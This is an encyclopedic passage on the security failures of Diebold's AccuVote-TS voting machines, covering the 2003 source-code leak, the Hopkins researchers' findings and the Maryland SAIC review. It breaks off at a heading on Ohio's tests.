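# Diebold voting machine security failures in US elections and what they showed about closed-source election software

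## Touchscreen voting in the United States and how the Diebold system worked, to 2002

Diebold Election Systems was an American maker of voting machines and a subsidiary of Diebold, Incorporated, an Ohio manufacturer of cash machines and bank security equipment. It sold touchscreen machines, optical scanners for paper ballots, and software that set up elections and added up the results. Its best-known product, the AccuVote-TS, was a direct-recording electronic machine (DRE), which shows the ballot on a screen and stores each vote in its own memory, with no paper ballot. Georgia and Maryland bought it for statewide use. Like other vendors, Diebold kept its software secret. In 2003 part of that software appeared on the internet, and over the following years independent researchers and state governments found basic security flaws that official testing had missed. The company renamed itself Premier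 Election Solutions in 2007, and its parent sold it in 2009.

### Why states bought touchscreens

States run American elections but leave most of the work to counties and towns. The Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project, a group of engineers, computer scientists and political scientists formed after the 2000 presidential election, counted more than three thousand local offices doing that work that year. Its July 2001 report, *Voting: What Is, What Could Be*, described five voting technologies. A third of voters punched holes in cards, slightly more than a quarter marked paper ballots for an optical scanner, one in six used mechanical lever machines, one in ten used electronic machines, and one in a hundred marked ballots that officials counted by hand. Hand counting had declined because one American ballot can carry twenty offices and twenty ballot questions.

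The 2000 presidential election was decided by a very small margin in Florida, where the dispute centered on punch cards. Some voters had not pushed the punch all the way through the card, and others had punched two names for one office. The total changed each time officials ran the cards through the counter. They then had to judge cards by eye, without clear legal rules on what counted as a vote. About 3 percent of Florida's ballots carried no countable vote for president. The rate was higher in Georgia, Illinois and South Carolina, and in Chicago it was almost one in ten. The project estimated that 1.5 million people nationwide thought they had voted for president but had no vote counted.

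The project advised replacing punch cards and lever machines with paper ballots that voters feed into a scanner at the polling place. These scanners lost about half as many votes and left paper to recount. The project also allowed for "any electronic technology proven in field tests", but in 2001 there was little such proof. Few counties used touchscreens, and Beaver County, Pennsylvania, had reported many unrecorded votes on a new touchscreen system. Researchers from Caltech and MIT had earlier advised a Florida task force that electronic voting was "in its infancy".

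Most states that gave up punch cards switched to DREs, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Can Electronic Voting Machines Be Trusted*. The computer scientist Barbara Simons wrote in 2005 that some people had concluded from Florida that paper could not be counted reliably, and that promoters offered paperless machines as the cure. Many election officials expected the machines to be cheaper and more dependable. The machines also gave results soon after the polls closed, and officials did not have to print, guard and transport paper ballots. Capital News Service (2003) reported that a Maryland committee under a former secretary of state, John Willis, concluded in 2001 that computerized systems counted votes better than any others, and the state chose touchscreens on that basis. Disabled voters had a better argument for the machines, because a blind voter could use the AccuVote-TS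 alone, with a recorded voice and a keypad. Diebold Election Systems (2002) advertised this as full and private access to the ballot.

The Help America Vote Act, which became law on October 29, 2002, offered states $4,000 in federal money for every precinct that had used punch cards or lever machines in November 2000. States that took the money had to replace those machines by the November 2004 general election, or by 2006 if they obtained a waiver. Those that missed their deadline had to repay a share of the money. Congress authorized $650 million for these replacements and for general improvements, plus $3 billion over three fiscal years to help states meet new standards. Pew put the total for the Act at $3.86 billion in a briefing.

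From January 2006, those standards required every voting system used in a federal election to let voters check and correct their choices before casting them. Each polling place also needed at least one machine that disabled people could use, and the only example the Act named was a DRE. The Act did not require states to buy touchscreens for everyone else, but election officials generally regarded them as the best way to comply, The Washington Times (2003) reported. The Act also called for "a permanent paper record with a manual audit capacity", but it required only that voters could correct their choices before the system produced this record, not that they see it. A vendor could therefore argue that a machine complied if it printed its stored votes after the polls had closed.

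States decided on the first large purchases before the Act. Maryland had settled on touchscreens in 2001, and Georgia signed its contract with Diebold in May 2002, five months before the law passed. The Act let states recover some earlier costs and gave the others a deadline.

### From I-Mark to Diebold

I-Mark Systems, a small firm founded in 1995, developed the touchscreen voting machine that became the AccuVote-TS. Voters started it with a smartcard. Global Election Systems, which Diebold later bought, was formed in 1991 and based in McKinney, Texas, and made the AccuVote scanner for paper ballots. Global bought I-Mark in 1997, according to ATM Marketplace's *Diebold agrees to $26 million purchase price for Global Election Systems* (2001). A 1998 list of approved equipment from the National Association of State Election Directors still had the touchscreen under I-Mark's name and the scanner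 under Global's.

Diebold, Incorporated entered the voting business through Brazil. In late 1999 it bought Procomp, a Brazilian maker of bank machines, which soon afterwards won a $105.5 million order for about 187,000 voting terminals. Diebold (2001) announced in June 2001 that it intended to buy Global Election Systems, whose scanners and touchscreens were then in more than 850 North American jurisdictions. It expected the US market to bring in $1.5 billion to $2 billion in hardware sales within five years. It said that buying Global's American product avoided the "lengthy certification and development process" that its own Brazilian machine would have needed. (Certification is official approval of a particular version of a voting system.) The sale closed in January 2002 for about $26 million, according to ATM Marketplace's *Diebold completes acquisition of Global Election Systems* (2002).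 The voting software Diebold sold that year therefore came largely from Global.

Georgia's $54 million contract with Diebold covered more than 19,000 machines, and its counties bought about 3,000 more. On November 5, 2002, Georgia used more than 22,000 of them in the country's first statewide touchscreen election, and nearly 33,000 Diebold voting stations were in use nationwide, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Diebold declares Georgia touchscreen election a success* (2002). Maryland first bought machines for a few counties. It later signed a $55 million contract for more than 11,000, according to a news report reposted by the campaign group VotersUnite. All its counties were to use them in the March 2004 primary.

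The subsidy of $4,000 a precinct was small compared with the price of the machines. Georgia paid around $2,800 a machine and put about seven in each precinct, and Maryland's contract works out at nearly $5,000 a machine.

In September 2003, the *New York Times* article *Report Raises Electronic Vote Security Issues* (Schwartz, 2003) reported more than 33,000 AccuVote-TS machines in 38 states, though other accounts from the time give 37 states. The state count probably also includes Diebold's scanners, since American Banker's *Diebold supplements ATM biz with voting terminals* reported that Global already had equipment of some kind in 39 states in 2001. The number of machines is therefore the safer measure of how far touchscreens had spread.

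### An election on the AccuVote-TS

The AccuVote-TS was a portable computer with a 15-inch touchscreen and a card reader. It ran Diebold's voting program on Windows CE, a Microsoft operating system for small devices. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) is the most detailed early account of that program and covers the April 2002 version.

Programmers write such a program as source code, which people with training can read. In this case it ran to about 49,600 lines. A compiler then translates the source code into instructions for the processor, and only this translated form, which very few people can understand directly, goes into the machine. Reading the source code therefore reveals what a voting machine will do only if the vendor built the installed program from that same code and nobody has replaced it since. *Direct Recording Electronic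 Voting Machines*, a set of lecture notes by Jones, a computer scientist who examined voting machines for Iowa, lists the difficulty of proving this among the weaknesses of all DREs. SAIC (2003), a contractor that reviewed the system for Maryland, advised the state to verify before use that each machine held the certified version.

Officials at the county office set up each election on a computer running a Diebold program called GEMS. They entered the contests, the candidates and their parties, and GEMS produced the ballot definition, the file that told each voting machine what to show and how to record each choice. A mistake or deliberate change in this file could make every machine in the county record votes for one candidate as votes for another. The county therefore had to trust the GEMS program, the people who prepared the file, and anyone else with access to the computer.

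Staff could then carry the ballot definition to the machines on a removable memory card, or the machines could fetch it over a local network, a telephone line or the internet. Authentication confirms that a machine is talking to the county's computer and not to an impostor. An integrity check confirms that nobody has altered the data on the way. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the file and sends it with the file, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If a single character of the file has changed, the codes will not match. Without these checks, the county has to trust everyone who handles the card or the line.

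On election day a voter gave a name at the desk, and a poll worker handed over a voter card, which was a smartcard (a plastic card with a chip). The card could also hold the voter's party so that the right ballot came up in a primary. The voter put it into the machine, which checked that it was a voter card and displayed the ballot. The rule of one vote per person now depended on authentication, the machine's ability to tell a genuine, unused card from a counterfeit. It also depended on poll workers. Iowa's later rules for the AccuVote-TSx, the successor model, barred officials from programming a card until its voter was ready and a machine was free (Iowa Legislature, 2008).

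The voter touched the candidates' names, reviewed a summary and confirmed it. The machine then stored the vote and cancelled the card, which went back to the desk for the next voter. The summary let voters catch their own mistakes, but it could not reveal a fault in the program, because the same program displayed the summary and stored the vote, and nobody could see whether the two matched. In a brochure for the TSx, Diebold Election Systems promised that the machine immediately encrypted every ballot and stored it redundantly. Encryption makes data unreadable without a key, so it protects the secrecy of stored votes if the key stays secret. Extra copies protect against a failed chip, but if the program records the wrong candidate, the machine encrypts and copies the wrong vote.

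To close the polls, a poll worker inserted a special card (one type also required a PIN) and confirmed that voting was over. The machine wrote its results to the memory card and could also send them to the county electronically. The county relied on the machine to prevent anyone else from closing the polls, and on the people carrying the memory card to deliver it unchanged.

GEMS collected the results from all the machines and added them up, so it had to distinguish real results from false ones and add correctly. Kohno and colleagues did not have the source code for GEMS, so they could not tell whether it made even simple checks, such as whether a polling place had reported more votes than it had voters. They listed election officials, Diebold's programmers and the developers of the underlying operating system among the insiders who could misuse the system.

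### Secret ballots and secret software

Banks also depend on complicated software, and the parent company had built its business on machines that handle money. But a bank records every transaction under a customer's name. The customer gets a receipt and a statement and can report a wrong balance, and the bank can then trace the error and reverse it. A voting machine must not record votes under voters' names. In the nineteenth century, as the Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project recounted, American voters could show how they had voted, and some traded their votes for money, food or alcohol. Nearly all the states adopted the secret ballot to stop this. As a result, neither voters nor officials can check afterwards how a particular person's vote was recorded.

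If a faulty program had moved one vote in fifty from one candidate to another, every voter would still have seen a correct summary screen. The number of votes would have matched the number of people who had signed in, and the result would have looked like an ordinary close election. A recount of paper ballots could expose such an error, but a recount on a paperless machine only reads the same memory again. Feldman, Halderman and Felten, three Princeton computer scientists who tested an AccuVote-TS in 2006, wrote that many in their field expected failures of paperless machines to go unnoticed for this reason.

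The vendors still opposed making the source code public, mainly on security grounds. In the July 2003 version of *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, Kohno and colleagues reported that outsiders could see neither the code nor the certification test results, and that vendors defended this as necessary to keep the systems safe. On this view, an attacker who cannot read a program will have more trouble finding its mistakes, and private laboratories had already examined the system in confidence before states approved it. Secrecy also kept a commercial product from competitors. Security specialists had long distrusted relying on secrecy for protection, which they call security through obscurity. Copies leak, employees leave, and a patient attacker can learn a good deal from the machine itself, so specialists prefer designs that stay safe even when everything except the keys is known. The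 Caltech/MIT group had worried about secret counting software in 2001, a year before Georgia used it in an election. Its members worried less about fraud at a single lever machine than about interference with the count, where one person could shift many votes at once.

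## The leaked source code and its first independent analysis, 2003

### The open server

In January 2003, Diebold's voting software was on an internet server that anyone could open. An old Global Election Systems web page had a link marked "FTP" (file transfer protocol) that led to thousands of company files, and the server required no user name. Bev Harris, whose book on electronic voting came out that July, broke the story on February 5. In *System Integrity Flaw Discovered At Diebold Election Systems*, Harris (2003) credited the discovery to whistleblowers who had used an ordinary Google search. In *Black Box Voting*, Harris (2004) described clicking the link herself and put the number of files at 40,000. The two accounts differ on who found the files first, but both indicate that finding them took no skill.

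The server held program files, hardware specifications, election results and replacement files for GEMS, the county election program. Guy Lancaster, who had built and maintained the company's internal website, told Harris that staff, counties, cities and certification boards used the server to exchange files. It had been running for "quite some years", since before Diebold bought Global, and he thought it had been open during the 2002 election. Harris obtained an October 2000 e-mail in which Lancaster worried that the company was offering a service over "an untrusted network". The company ended anonymous access around January 29, 2003.

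Visitors could upload files as well as download them. This was arguably worse than the loss of secrecy, because technicians took program updates from the same server, and an intruder could have replaced a genuine file with an altered one. Harris's article reported no instance of this. She could not read code herself and relied on comments programmers sent her.

By the summer, copies of the files had spread to websites around the world. One file was an archive from a version-control system, which keeps every version of a program's source code with the date of each change, the programmer's name and often a note explaining why. Outsiders could therefore read the AccuVote-TS program and follow how its programmers had written it. For the full history of the leak, Kohno and colleagues refer readers to *The Case of the Diebold FTP Site* by Douglas Jones, the computer scientist who had examined voting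 machines for Iowa.

### What the researchers had to work with

Aviel Rubin, a computer security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, gave the code to two doctoral students, Tadayoshi Kohno and Adam Stubblefield, and Dan Wallach of Rice University joined them. They released their report on July 23, 2003, two days after Diebold completed its agreement with Maryland. A revised version appeared at a security conference of the IEEE, an engineers' association, in May 2004.

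Kohno and colleagues studied version 4.3.1 of the program, which dated from April 2002 and was written in C++. They had neither a voting machine nor the source code for GEMS. They confirmed that the code was complete by compiling it and running it on an ordinary Windows computer, but their findings came from reading it. They did not open the password-protected files. They explained that the passwords were already circulating online, but that opening the files might have exposed them to liability under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking such protection.

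In July 2003 the four researchers could not prove that the code was Diebold's, but its copyright notices named Diebold and Global, and its behavior matched Diebold's public descriptions of the product. Diebold soon removed most of the doubt when its spokesman, Joe Richardson, said that the software on the server was "about a year old" and might have changed since, as Schwartz (2003) reported in *Computer Voting Is Open to Easy Fraud, Experts Say*.

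The researchers asked who could carry out each attack: a voter, a poll worker, an employee of an internet provider, or a programmer at Diebold or at the maker of the operating system. Critics of electronic voting had mostly worried about insiders, but a voter alone could carry out several of the attacks in the report.

### Counterfeit voter cards

The chip in a smartcard can hold a secret key and use it without revealing it. In a sound design, the machine sends the card a new random number, and the card returns an answer that only someone with the key could calculate. Recording an earlier exchange doesn't help an attacker, because the next number will be different.

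Diebold's cards performed no cryptography. The card and the machine exchanged predictable, unencrypted messages, and the machine accepted any card that gave the expected replies. The public could buy blank programmable cards, and Stubblefield told Schwartz that anyone with $100 worth of computer equipment could make working counterfeits.

The machine cancelled a used card by instructing it to change its own status. A counterfeit card could ignore the instruction, which would let its holder vote repeatedly without leaving the booth.

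Officials might notice afterwards that a machine held more votes than the polling place had voters, if poll workers had kept an accurate count and GEMS or somebody at the county compared the two numbers. They could not have corrected the result, because they could not tell forged votes from real ones. The machine recorded a card's serial number only when a voter left without casting a vote. One election official suggested that everybody could vote again in such a case, which Kohno and colleagues did not consider workable.

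The cards that poll workers used had the same weakness. With a counterfeit administrator card, a voter could see partial results or close the election on a machine. The genuine card required a PIN, but the machine read the expected PIN, unencrypted, from the card itself, so a forger could choose one. Several people acting together could have shut down a polling place for an hour or two in a neighborhood that favored one candidate. Even if poll workers restarted the machines, voters who had come on their lunch hour might not have returned.

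### One key for every machine

The AccuVote-TS encrypted the votes and the event log in its memory with DES, a federal encryption standard from 1977. The programmers had written a single key into the source code, so every machine used the same one. The version archive showed that nobody had changed the key since at least December 1998.

Anyone who had the source code, or could copy the installed program from one machine, could find the key. That person could then read, change or add votes on any other machine whose stored votes they could access, and the false records would look exactly like the true ones. If each machine had had its own key, a leaked key would have exposed only one machine. DES was also out of date by then, since a computer could try every possible DES key in a short time. The program also started each encryption from the same fixed value, although its encryption method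 requires a fresh random one. As a result, records that begin alike also begin alike after encryption, which gives an observer information about their contents.

Jones had asked the vendor about the key almost six years earlier. In 1996 a subcontractor of Wyle Laboratories, a private company that tested voting systems against the federal standards, had examined I-Mark's touchscreen system. The reviewer called its software the best voting software they had ever seen and particularly praised its use of DES. Global brought the same system before Iowa's board of examiners on November 6, 1997. In *Declaration of Dr. Douglas W. Jones*, a sworn statement from a 2006 lawsuit, Jones recalled asking how the vendor created and distributed its keys, which is the hard part of any system that relies on a shared secret. He had difficulty getting an answer, but was eventually told that the problem did not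 arise because there was only one key, and every copy of the program contained it.

The minutes of that public meeting record Jones's concern and include the statement that "all machines use the same key". He told Global's two representatives that a shared key might do for a prototype, but they needed something better before the system went into wide use. Until then, he said, they would have to guard the source code closely and erase the program from any machine they sold or threw away. One of the representatives, Bob Urosevich, later headed Diebold Election Systems.

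Jones assumed that the company had fixed the problem and saw no need to alert the press. In July 2003 he learned from the Hopkins report that it had not. He had thought the design tolerable for a time if the code stayed secret, but Global and then Diebold had kept the key in the code and put the code on an open server. The official testing laboratory's failure to catch the flaw alarmed Jones as much as the flaw itself. He gave this account in a statement for plaintiffs challenging the use of Diebold machines, but the minutes support its central point. By the time he signed the statement, a California review had found the same key in the successor model, the AccuVote-TSx.

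Before encrypting each record, the program calculated a checksum, a short number it used to check the data when it read the record again. The type it used, a cyclic redundancy check, detects accidental damage, such as that caused by a failing memory chip. This one had 65,536 possible values, so it would miss random damage about once in 65,536 cases. It gave no real protection against deliberate changes, because the calculation involved no secret, and anyone who changed a vote could calculate the new checksum and store it with the new vote. Integrity checks that used a secret key were standard practice by then. The program also left the checksum unencrypted, which revealed some information about the vote it belonged to.

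### Changing the order of the candidates

The ballot definition file had no encryption or checksum, and candidates' names appeared in it as plain text. Someone alone with a machine the night before an election could alter the file. If a county sent it over a network, an employee of the internet provider could also alter it in transit.

The most instructive attack relies on how the machine stored its results. It recorded how many votes went to each position in the list of candidates, without the candidates' names. The county then matched positions to names using its own copy of the list.

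Suppose the county's list has Adams first and Baker second, and somebody has swapped the two on one machine. Of 500 voters, 300 touch Adams and 200 touch Baker.

| Position | Name on the altered machine | Votes stored | Name on the county's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baker | 200 | Adams |
| 2 | Adams | 300 | Baker |

Adams won by 100 votes on this machine, but the county's total counts it as a 100-vote win for Baker. Neither the voters' summary screens nor a second reading of the machine's memory would reveal the error.

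The swap would not help an attacker where the candidates were evenly matched, so an attacker would choose places where one party was known to be stronger. The altered list may also remain on the machine as evidence. Kohno and colleagues wrote that a post-election audit could discover such an attack but might not be able to correct it.

A small error in such a file can affect many votes. In New Mexico in 2000, a worker accidentally entered the wrong party affiliations, and officials miscounted more than 65,000 votes. Kohno and colleagues cited the case without suggesting that the worker meant harm or that the mistake changed the result.

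The ballot definition also contained the login details that machines used to report results over a telephone line. Anyone who read the file could learn most of what they needed to pose as a voting machine and send the county false totals. Other files were also unprotected. A draft federal standard required each machine to count all the votes ever cast on it, as a check on the number reported for a single election. The AccuVote-TS kept this count in an ordinary file, so anyone able to edit the file could create a mismatch and cast doubt on an honest result.

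### Secrecy of the vote

The machine stored votes in the order in which people cast them. A poll worker who noted the order of voters at a machine and later obtained its records could match each voter to a ballot. Encryption did not prevent this, since one key decrypted every machine's records. This was as serious as the risk of a false count, because the system had to protect voters from bribery and pressure.

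Diebold's programmers had tried to hide the order of the votes. They gave each vote a serial number that was meant to look random, so that sorting by these numbers after the upload to the county would shuffle the votes. They produced the numbers with a linear congruential generator, which multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant, divides by a third and keeps the remainder. With small made-up constants, the rule might be to multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, this gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. The series looks irregular, but anyone who knows the rule and one of the numbers can work out every later one.

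The starting value for the program's random number generator came from fixed facts about the machine and the election, which an insider could know. A comment in the code cited Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* as the source of the formula. The book warns against using generators of this type for cryptography.

When a machine sent its results to the county electronically, it did not encrypt them. An employee of a telephone company or internet provider who could intercept the connection could read the votes or move some from one candidate to another. Kohno and colleagues thought that standard, widely available software for protecting such connections would have prevented most of these attacks.

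The machine's event log might have helped investigators, but it relied on the same key, and the researchers found no clear rule for what it recorded. A printer could make a second copy of the log as events happened, but if someone unplugged the printer, the machine kept no lasting record that printing had failed.

The program was supposed to back up the votes by keeping one copy in the machine's internal memory and another on the removable card. Under Windows CE, however, it checked for the card only by looking for a folder with a certain name, and a folder of that name could also exist in the internal memory. Both copies could then end up on the same storage device, and one hardware failure could destroy them both.

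### How the programmers worked

Kohno and three colleagues gave the programmers some credit for mostly avoiding buffer overflows, and found no glaring example. C++ programs are prone to this flaw, in which too much data spills into neighboring memory and may let an attacker take control.

"Analysis of an Electronic Voting System" was much more critical of the development process. The researchers found no design documents in the archive and no mention of any, though a project of this size would normally have them. Each programmer could apparently change any part of the system. Fixes carried no reference numbers from a list of known faults. Only one note in the whole change history pointed to outside review, and it recorded a change in the style of some code "to meet Wyle requirements". The security flaws remained.

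Other notes in the code listed unfinished work, and often stayed there for months while programmers changed the lines around them. They covered tasks such as timing the audio for blind voters, but none marked the security flaws as something to fix. In September 2000 someone added a library of ready-made cryptographic functions to a separate part of the archive, but apparently no one ever used it.

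Poor documentation makes fraud harder to detect, because reviewers who cannot tell what a piece of code is for are unlikely to notice when a programmer slips in something harmful. The researchers judged that a complete review of the program would be nearly impossible. They found no hidden function for stealing votes, but added that the other flaws meant an attacker would not have needed one.

### What the authors did not claim

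The researchers had no evidence that anyone had used these flaws in an election, as the news report *Researchers Call Electronic Voting System Flawed* noted. Some people online were already arguing that Diebold had designed its software for fraud. Rubin called this "ludicrous" in his interview with Schwartz and blamed poor design. Stubblefield said that similar scrutiny would turn up flaws in all but the most rigorously produced software. The four researchers did not know of any changes to the code after April 2002.

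In July 2003 Kohno and colleagues asked society to "carefully consider the risks" of electronic voting. They were firmer in the 2004 version of their paper, where they called the system "unsuitable for use in a general election". By then, contractors for Maryland and Ohio had confirmed many of the flaws in newer releases of the software. In both versions, Kohno and colleagues recommended a paper record that voters could check, so that voters could catch a wrong vote without anyone having to trust the program.

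"Analysis of an Electronic Voting System" reported that an outsider could have discovered and carried out even the most serious of the outsider attacks without the source code. The voter card and the machine exchanged data at the polling place in the same pattern each time, so a determined voter could learn the pattern by observation. Keeping the code secret had not made the cards safe, and it had kept independent experts from pointing out the problem.

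The four had the code in front of them when they worked out what an outsider could have learned without it, and they had not yet tried the attack on a real machine. They also acknowledged that counterfeiting an administrator card was easier for someone who knew the code or could handle a genuine card. Secrecy probably slowed down some attackers, but only while the code stayed secret, and Diebold had left it on an open server for an unknown length of time.

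### Diebold's rebuttal and the researchers' reply

The report brought a dispute among specialists to wide public attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)*. A spokeswoman for the National Association of Secretaries of State told The Washington Times in August that a number of states were reexamining the machines' security. Many election officials sided with the company and said the researchers did not understand the layers of protection around a real election.

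Diebold published its *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) within two days. The company objected that the researchers had examined an old version of the program on a personal computer, under an operating system the program was not designed for. It said that a voting machine had no keyboard, disk drives or permanent internet connection. It also said that the built-in card reader made the exchange with a card hard to intercept, and that the data needed to counterfeit a card changed with each election. Finally, it accused the researchers of ignoring the people and procedures around the machine.

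The missing cryptography on the cards, the single key, the weak checksum and the order of the stored votes were all flaws in the source code and would be the same on any hardware. The fault in the backup copies arose only under Windows CE, but Diebold's machines used that system. Kohno and colleagues thought that most of the data required for the cards was probably the same everywhere and that an attacker could get the rest from a genuine card or an insider.

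The age of the code was a fairer objection, because the researchers could not know what Diebold had changed since April 2002. But the company did not say which flaws it had fixed. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, pointed out that at least 800 of the 2,140 files in the source archive dated from well into 2002, and that other files on the server were only weeks old when the server closed. In *Diebold GA Position Reversed Again*, Harris quoted a statement that the company could not determine whether counties had used the code in the November 2002 election, and replied that the version number in the code should settle the question.

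Diebold's objections about procedures had some merit. In July 2003 the researchers did not know how voters received their cards and thought they might come by mail. They also believed that counties loaded ballot definitions shortly before an election. Diebold explained that staff loaded them from an isolated server, tested the machine, locked it and attached a tamper-evident seal. Results sent by modem were unofficial, and a false total sent that way would not match the official results on the memory card.

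The researchers wrote a separate response and then revised their paper. In the 2004 version, poll workers hand out the voter cards. The researchers also accepted that the system could run without any network and that some places might forbid one, which weakened their argument about attacks over the internet. But they answered that carrying memory cards to the county office by hand also transmitted data, and that someone could tamper with a card on the way, using the key that every machine shared to rewrite the votes on it. They added that poll workers may not understand the procedures or be able to follow them on a busy day, and that a well-designed machine should stay safe when procedures fail.

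Diebold also argued that a dishonest programmer could hardly favor a candidate, because programmers worked with generic numbers and local officials supplied the names later. But the machine had to read the names and parties from the ballot definition to display them, so a malicious program could have read them too. The company said that such a programmer would also need help from its quality staff, the testing laboratories, observers and poll workers. The programmer would need their help only if they could recognize bad code, and Wyle's reviewer in 1996 had praised the encryption that Jones criticized a year later.

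Finally, Diebold said that it had an "extensive change control process" that outsiders would not see in the source code. The lack of such documents in the leaked archive was weak evidence against this, since the company could have kept them elsewhere. But by February 2004 Kohno and colleagues could quote SAIC, Maryland's contractor, as saying that Diebold had "developed, documented, and implemented" such a process, apparently after the first version of their own report came out. If so, the process was incomplete at best in July 2003.

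### Rubin and VoteHere

In August 2003, Rubin (2003) disclosed in *Prof. Avi Rubin On Relationship With Votehere Inc* that he had been on the technical advisory board of VoteHere, a Diebold competitor in electronic voting, for more than two years and held stock options in the company. He said he had never attended a meeting, had received only press clippings from the company and had forgotten the connection when the report came out. He resigned, returned the options and called his conduct "careless". Johns Hopkins had provided any funding the study received, and his three co-authors had no ties to any voting company.

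Diebold said it was "shocked and disappointed". Its *Response To JHU Prof's Disclosure With VoteHere* (August 19, 2003) argued that readers now had to consider "questions of bias" and repeated the company's earlier objections almost word for word. News of a second breach came out that month. According to a report circulated on the Information Security News mailing list, an intruder who had read about the open server had broken into a Diebold staff website earlier that year and copied internal files.

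Rubin should have disclosed the connection in July, and it was reasonable to read his public statements more cautiously afterwards. The connection has much less bearing on the technical findings, because the report identified the faulty parts of the program and anyone could check them in copies of the code online. Diebold did not deny that the key was in the code or that the cards lacked cryptography. It offered to work with states on "unbiased, constructive research" by third parties, using its current machines and software in a simulated election. Maryland and Ohio had both hired outside reviewers before the end of the year.

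## The reviews ordered by Maryland and Ohio, 2003 to 2004

Kohno and colleagues had examined only the code, and Diebold had replied that the code was out of date and that election procedures would stop the attacks. Maryland and Ohio could check both claims because they could obtain the current software, the machines and their officials' procedures.

### SAIC's risk assessment for Maryland

On August 5, 2003, two weeks after the Hopkins report, Governor Robert Ehrlich ordered an independent review. Maryland gave the work to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which already had a security contract with the state. SAIC's staff interviewed officials, visited sites, read manuals and examined the machines, and finished on August 26. The document list in SAIC's *Risk Assessment Report* (2003) shows that the source code arrived on August 15, so the reviewers had it for about eleven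 days.

SAIC followed a federal guide to risk assessment, in which reviewers list each weakness and the people who might exploit it. They rate the likelihood and the damage as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one rating. Existing safeguards can lower the likelihood rating, so a forged card is a smaller risk if poll workers will probably notice it, even if the flaw in the program remains. SAIC also found that the system did not meet all of Maryland's information security standards.

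SAIC "made many of the same observations" about the source code as the Hopkins researchers. It disagreed about how much they mattered in Maryland, where the voting machines normally had no network connection, the booths stood in the open, and counties had procedures against some of the attacks. For example, each voter signed a paper card, which an official put in the envelope for that voter's machine. After the polls closed, officials compared the number of cards with the number of votes in the machine's memory. If a voter signed in once and used a counterfeit smartcard to vote five times, there would be four more votes than cards.

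SAIC thought such controls reduced or removed many of the risks, but found that they often fell short of best practice and of Maryland's own security policy. It concluded overall that the system was "at high risk of compromise" because of both its technology and the state's policies and procedures.

Some findings contradicted Diebold's public defense. The company had said that results sent by modem were unofficial and that the memory cards would expose a false total. SAIC found that in Maryland the transmitted results became official after the canvass, the formal review of the returns, and that officials did not check all of them against the cards or the printed totals. The state also did not require encryption for these transmissions. Someone who altered the results in transit might have changed the official count undetected.

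The state board's GEMS server was on an internal network with internet access, although Diebold had described an isolated server and the system's security rules forbade any network connection. The state also distributed approved ballots through an FTP server, the same kind of server that Diebold's code had leaked from. SAIC advised the board to disconnect the GEMS server at once and rebuild it from trusted copies. It warned that several of its risk ratings would rise to high if any part of the system were on a network. Its milder view of the Hopkins findings therefore depended partly on isolation that the state had not fully achieved.

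Officials shared accounts on the GEMS computers, which made it impossible to hold one person responsible for a change. No rule required anyone to read the computer logs. Diebold loaded the software onto the voting machines, and the state did not check that it was the certified version. Training for election workers did not cover security, although SAIC relied on those workers' vigilance when it discounted the Hopkins attacks.

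SAIC did not examine earlier elections. It assumed that the counties it studied were typical of the rest and that the private testing laboratories had followed the federal standards. It could therefore show that Maryland was running the system carelessly, but not explain how a program with these flaws had passed certification.

### The redacted report and the full one

The state published the report on September 24 with about two thirds of it blacked out, according to Princeton CITP's *Report Claims Very Serious Diebold Voting Machine Flaws* (2006). The state removed the whole chapter of detailed findings, the software version numbers, the list of interviews and the titles of two of the high-risk findings.

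Two days before the November 2006 election, an activist blogger posted what appeared to be the complete SAIC report. Brad (2006), in *The Pentagon Papers Of E-Voting*, reported that it had 197 pages, compared with 38 in the public version, and that neither Ehrlich nor the full state board had ever seen it. Brad had no confirmation from SAIC, Diebold or the state that the document was genuine, and relied on Stephen Spoonamore, the head of a computer security firm, who was 99 percent sure that it was. The copy contained unexplained edits. Brad suggested that Diebold had made them, but his only evidence was the suspicions of specialists he had spoken to. Spoonamore believed that SAIC had not been allowed to review the source code of the complete system, though SAIC's document list shows that it received at least the code for the voting machines.

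There was a reasonable case for withholding some details while the machines were in use, since a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. But the redactions also kept outsiders from checking whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses. When a serious flaw in Diebold's machines became public in 2006, Rubin and Felten could not tell from the public version of the report whether SAIC had known about it.

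### Maryland goes ahead

Ehrlich announced on the day of publication that Maryland would install the machines statewide. In the press release carried in Scoop's *Diebold Moves Forward with Maryland Installation* (2003), he called SAIC's work "a positive independent review". He quoted its sentence about procedures reducing or eliminating many of the vulnerabilities, but left out the next sentence, about controls that fell short of best practice. The release also omitted the words "high risk of compromise", which Schwartz used to open his *New York Times* report the next day.

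The release listed twelve of the seventeen recommendations in SAIC's summary as ones the state board was adopting. The other five included checking that machines held the certified software, taking the state's GEMS server off the network, ending the use of the FTP server, and testing for malicious code set to run on a certain date. The board did not necessarily reject these. The Maryland State Board of Elections later reported on an undated web page, *Voting System Security*, that it had implemented every SAIC recommendation.

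Diebold made three changes to its product. The state could now set the smartcard codes, the machines encrypted results sent electronically, and election officials needed personal identification numbers to use the system. In a news report reposted by VotersUnite, however, the company maintained that most of the criticism concerned how election workers set up and monitored the machines. SAIC had partly supported this view by writing that any computerized voting system run under Maryland's policies would need the same remedies. But Diebold would not have needed to change its software if the problem had been only in the county offices, and the Hopkins researchers had complained in July about two of the three problems that the changes addressed.

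The election schedule was another reason to go ahead. Linda Lamone, the state's elections administrator, and Gilles Burger, the board's chairman, sent the board's plan to the budget department on September 23. Lamone and Burger (2003) wrote that the state could not bring in another system before the March 2004 primary, and that trying to do so might endanger the November election. Maryland had signed its contract in July, and by September a delay would have been expensive and disruptive.

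Before Maryland bought any Diebold machines, a committee set up to evaluate the bids declined to endorse any vendor, according to Bell (2007) in *Linda Schade, et al. v. Maryland State Board of Elections, et al*, an opinion of the state's highest court. The committee recommended rejecting all the proposals and not buying electronic machines at all.

### Compuware's tests for Ohio

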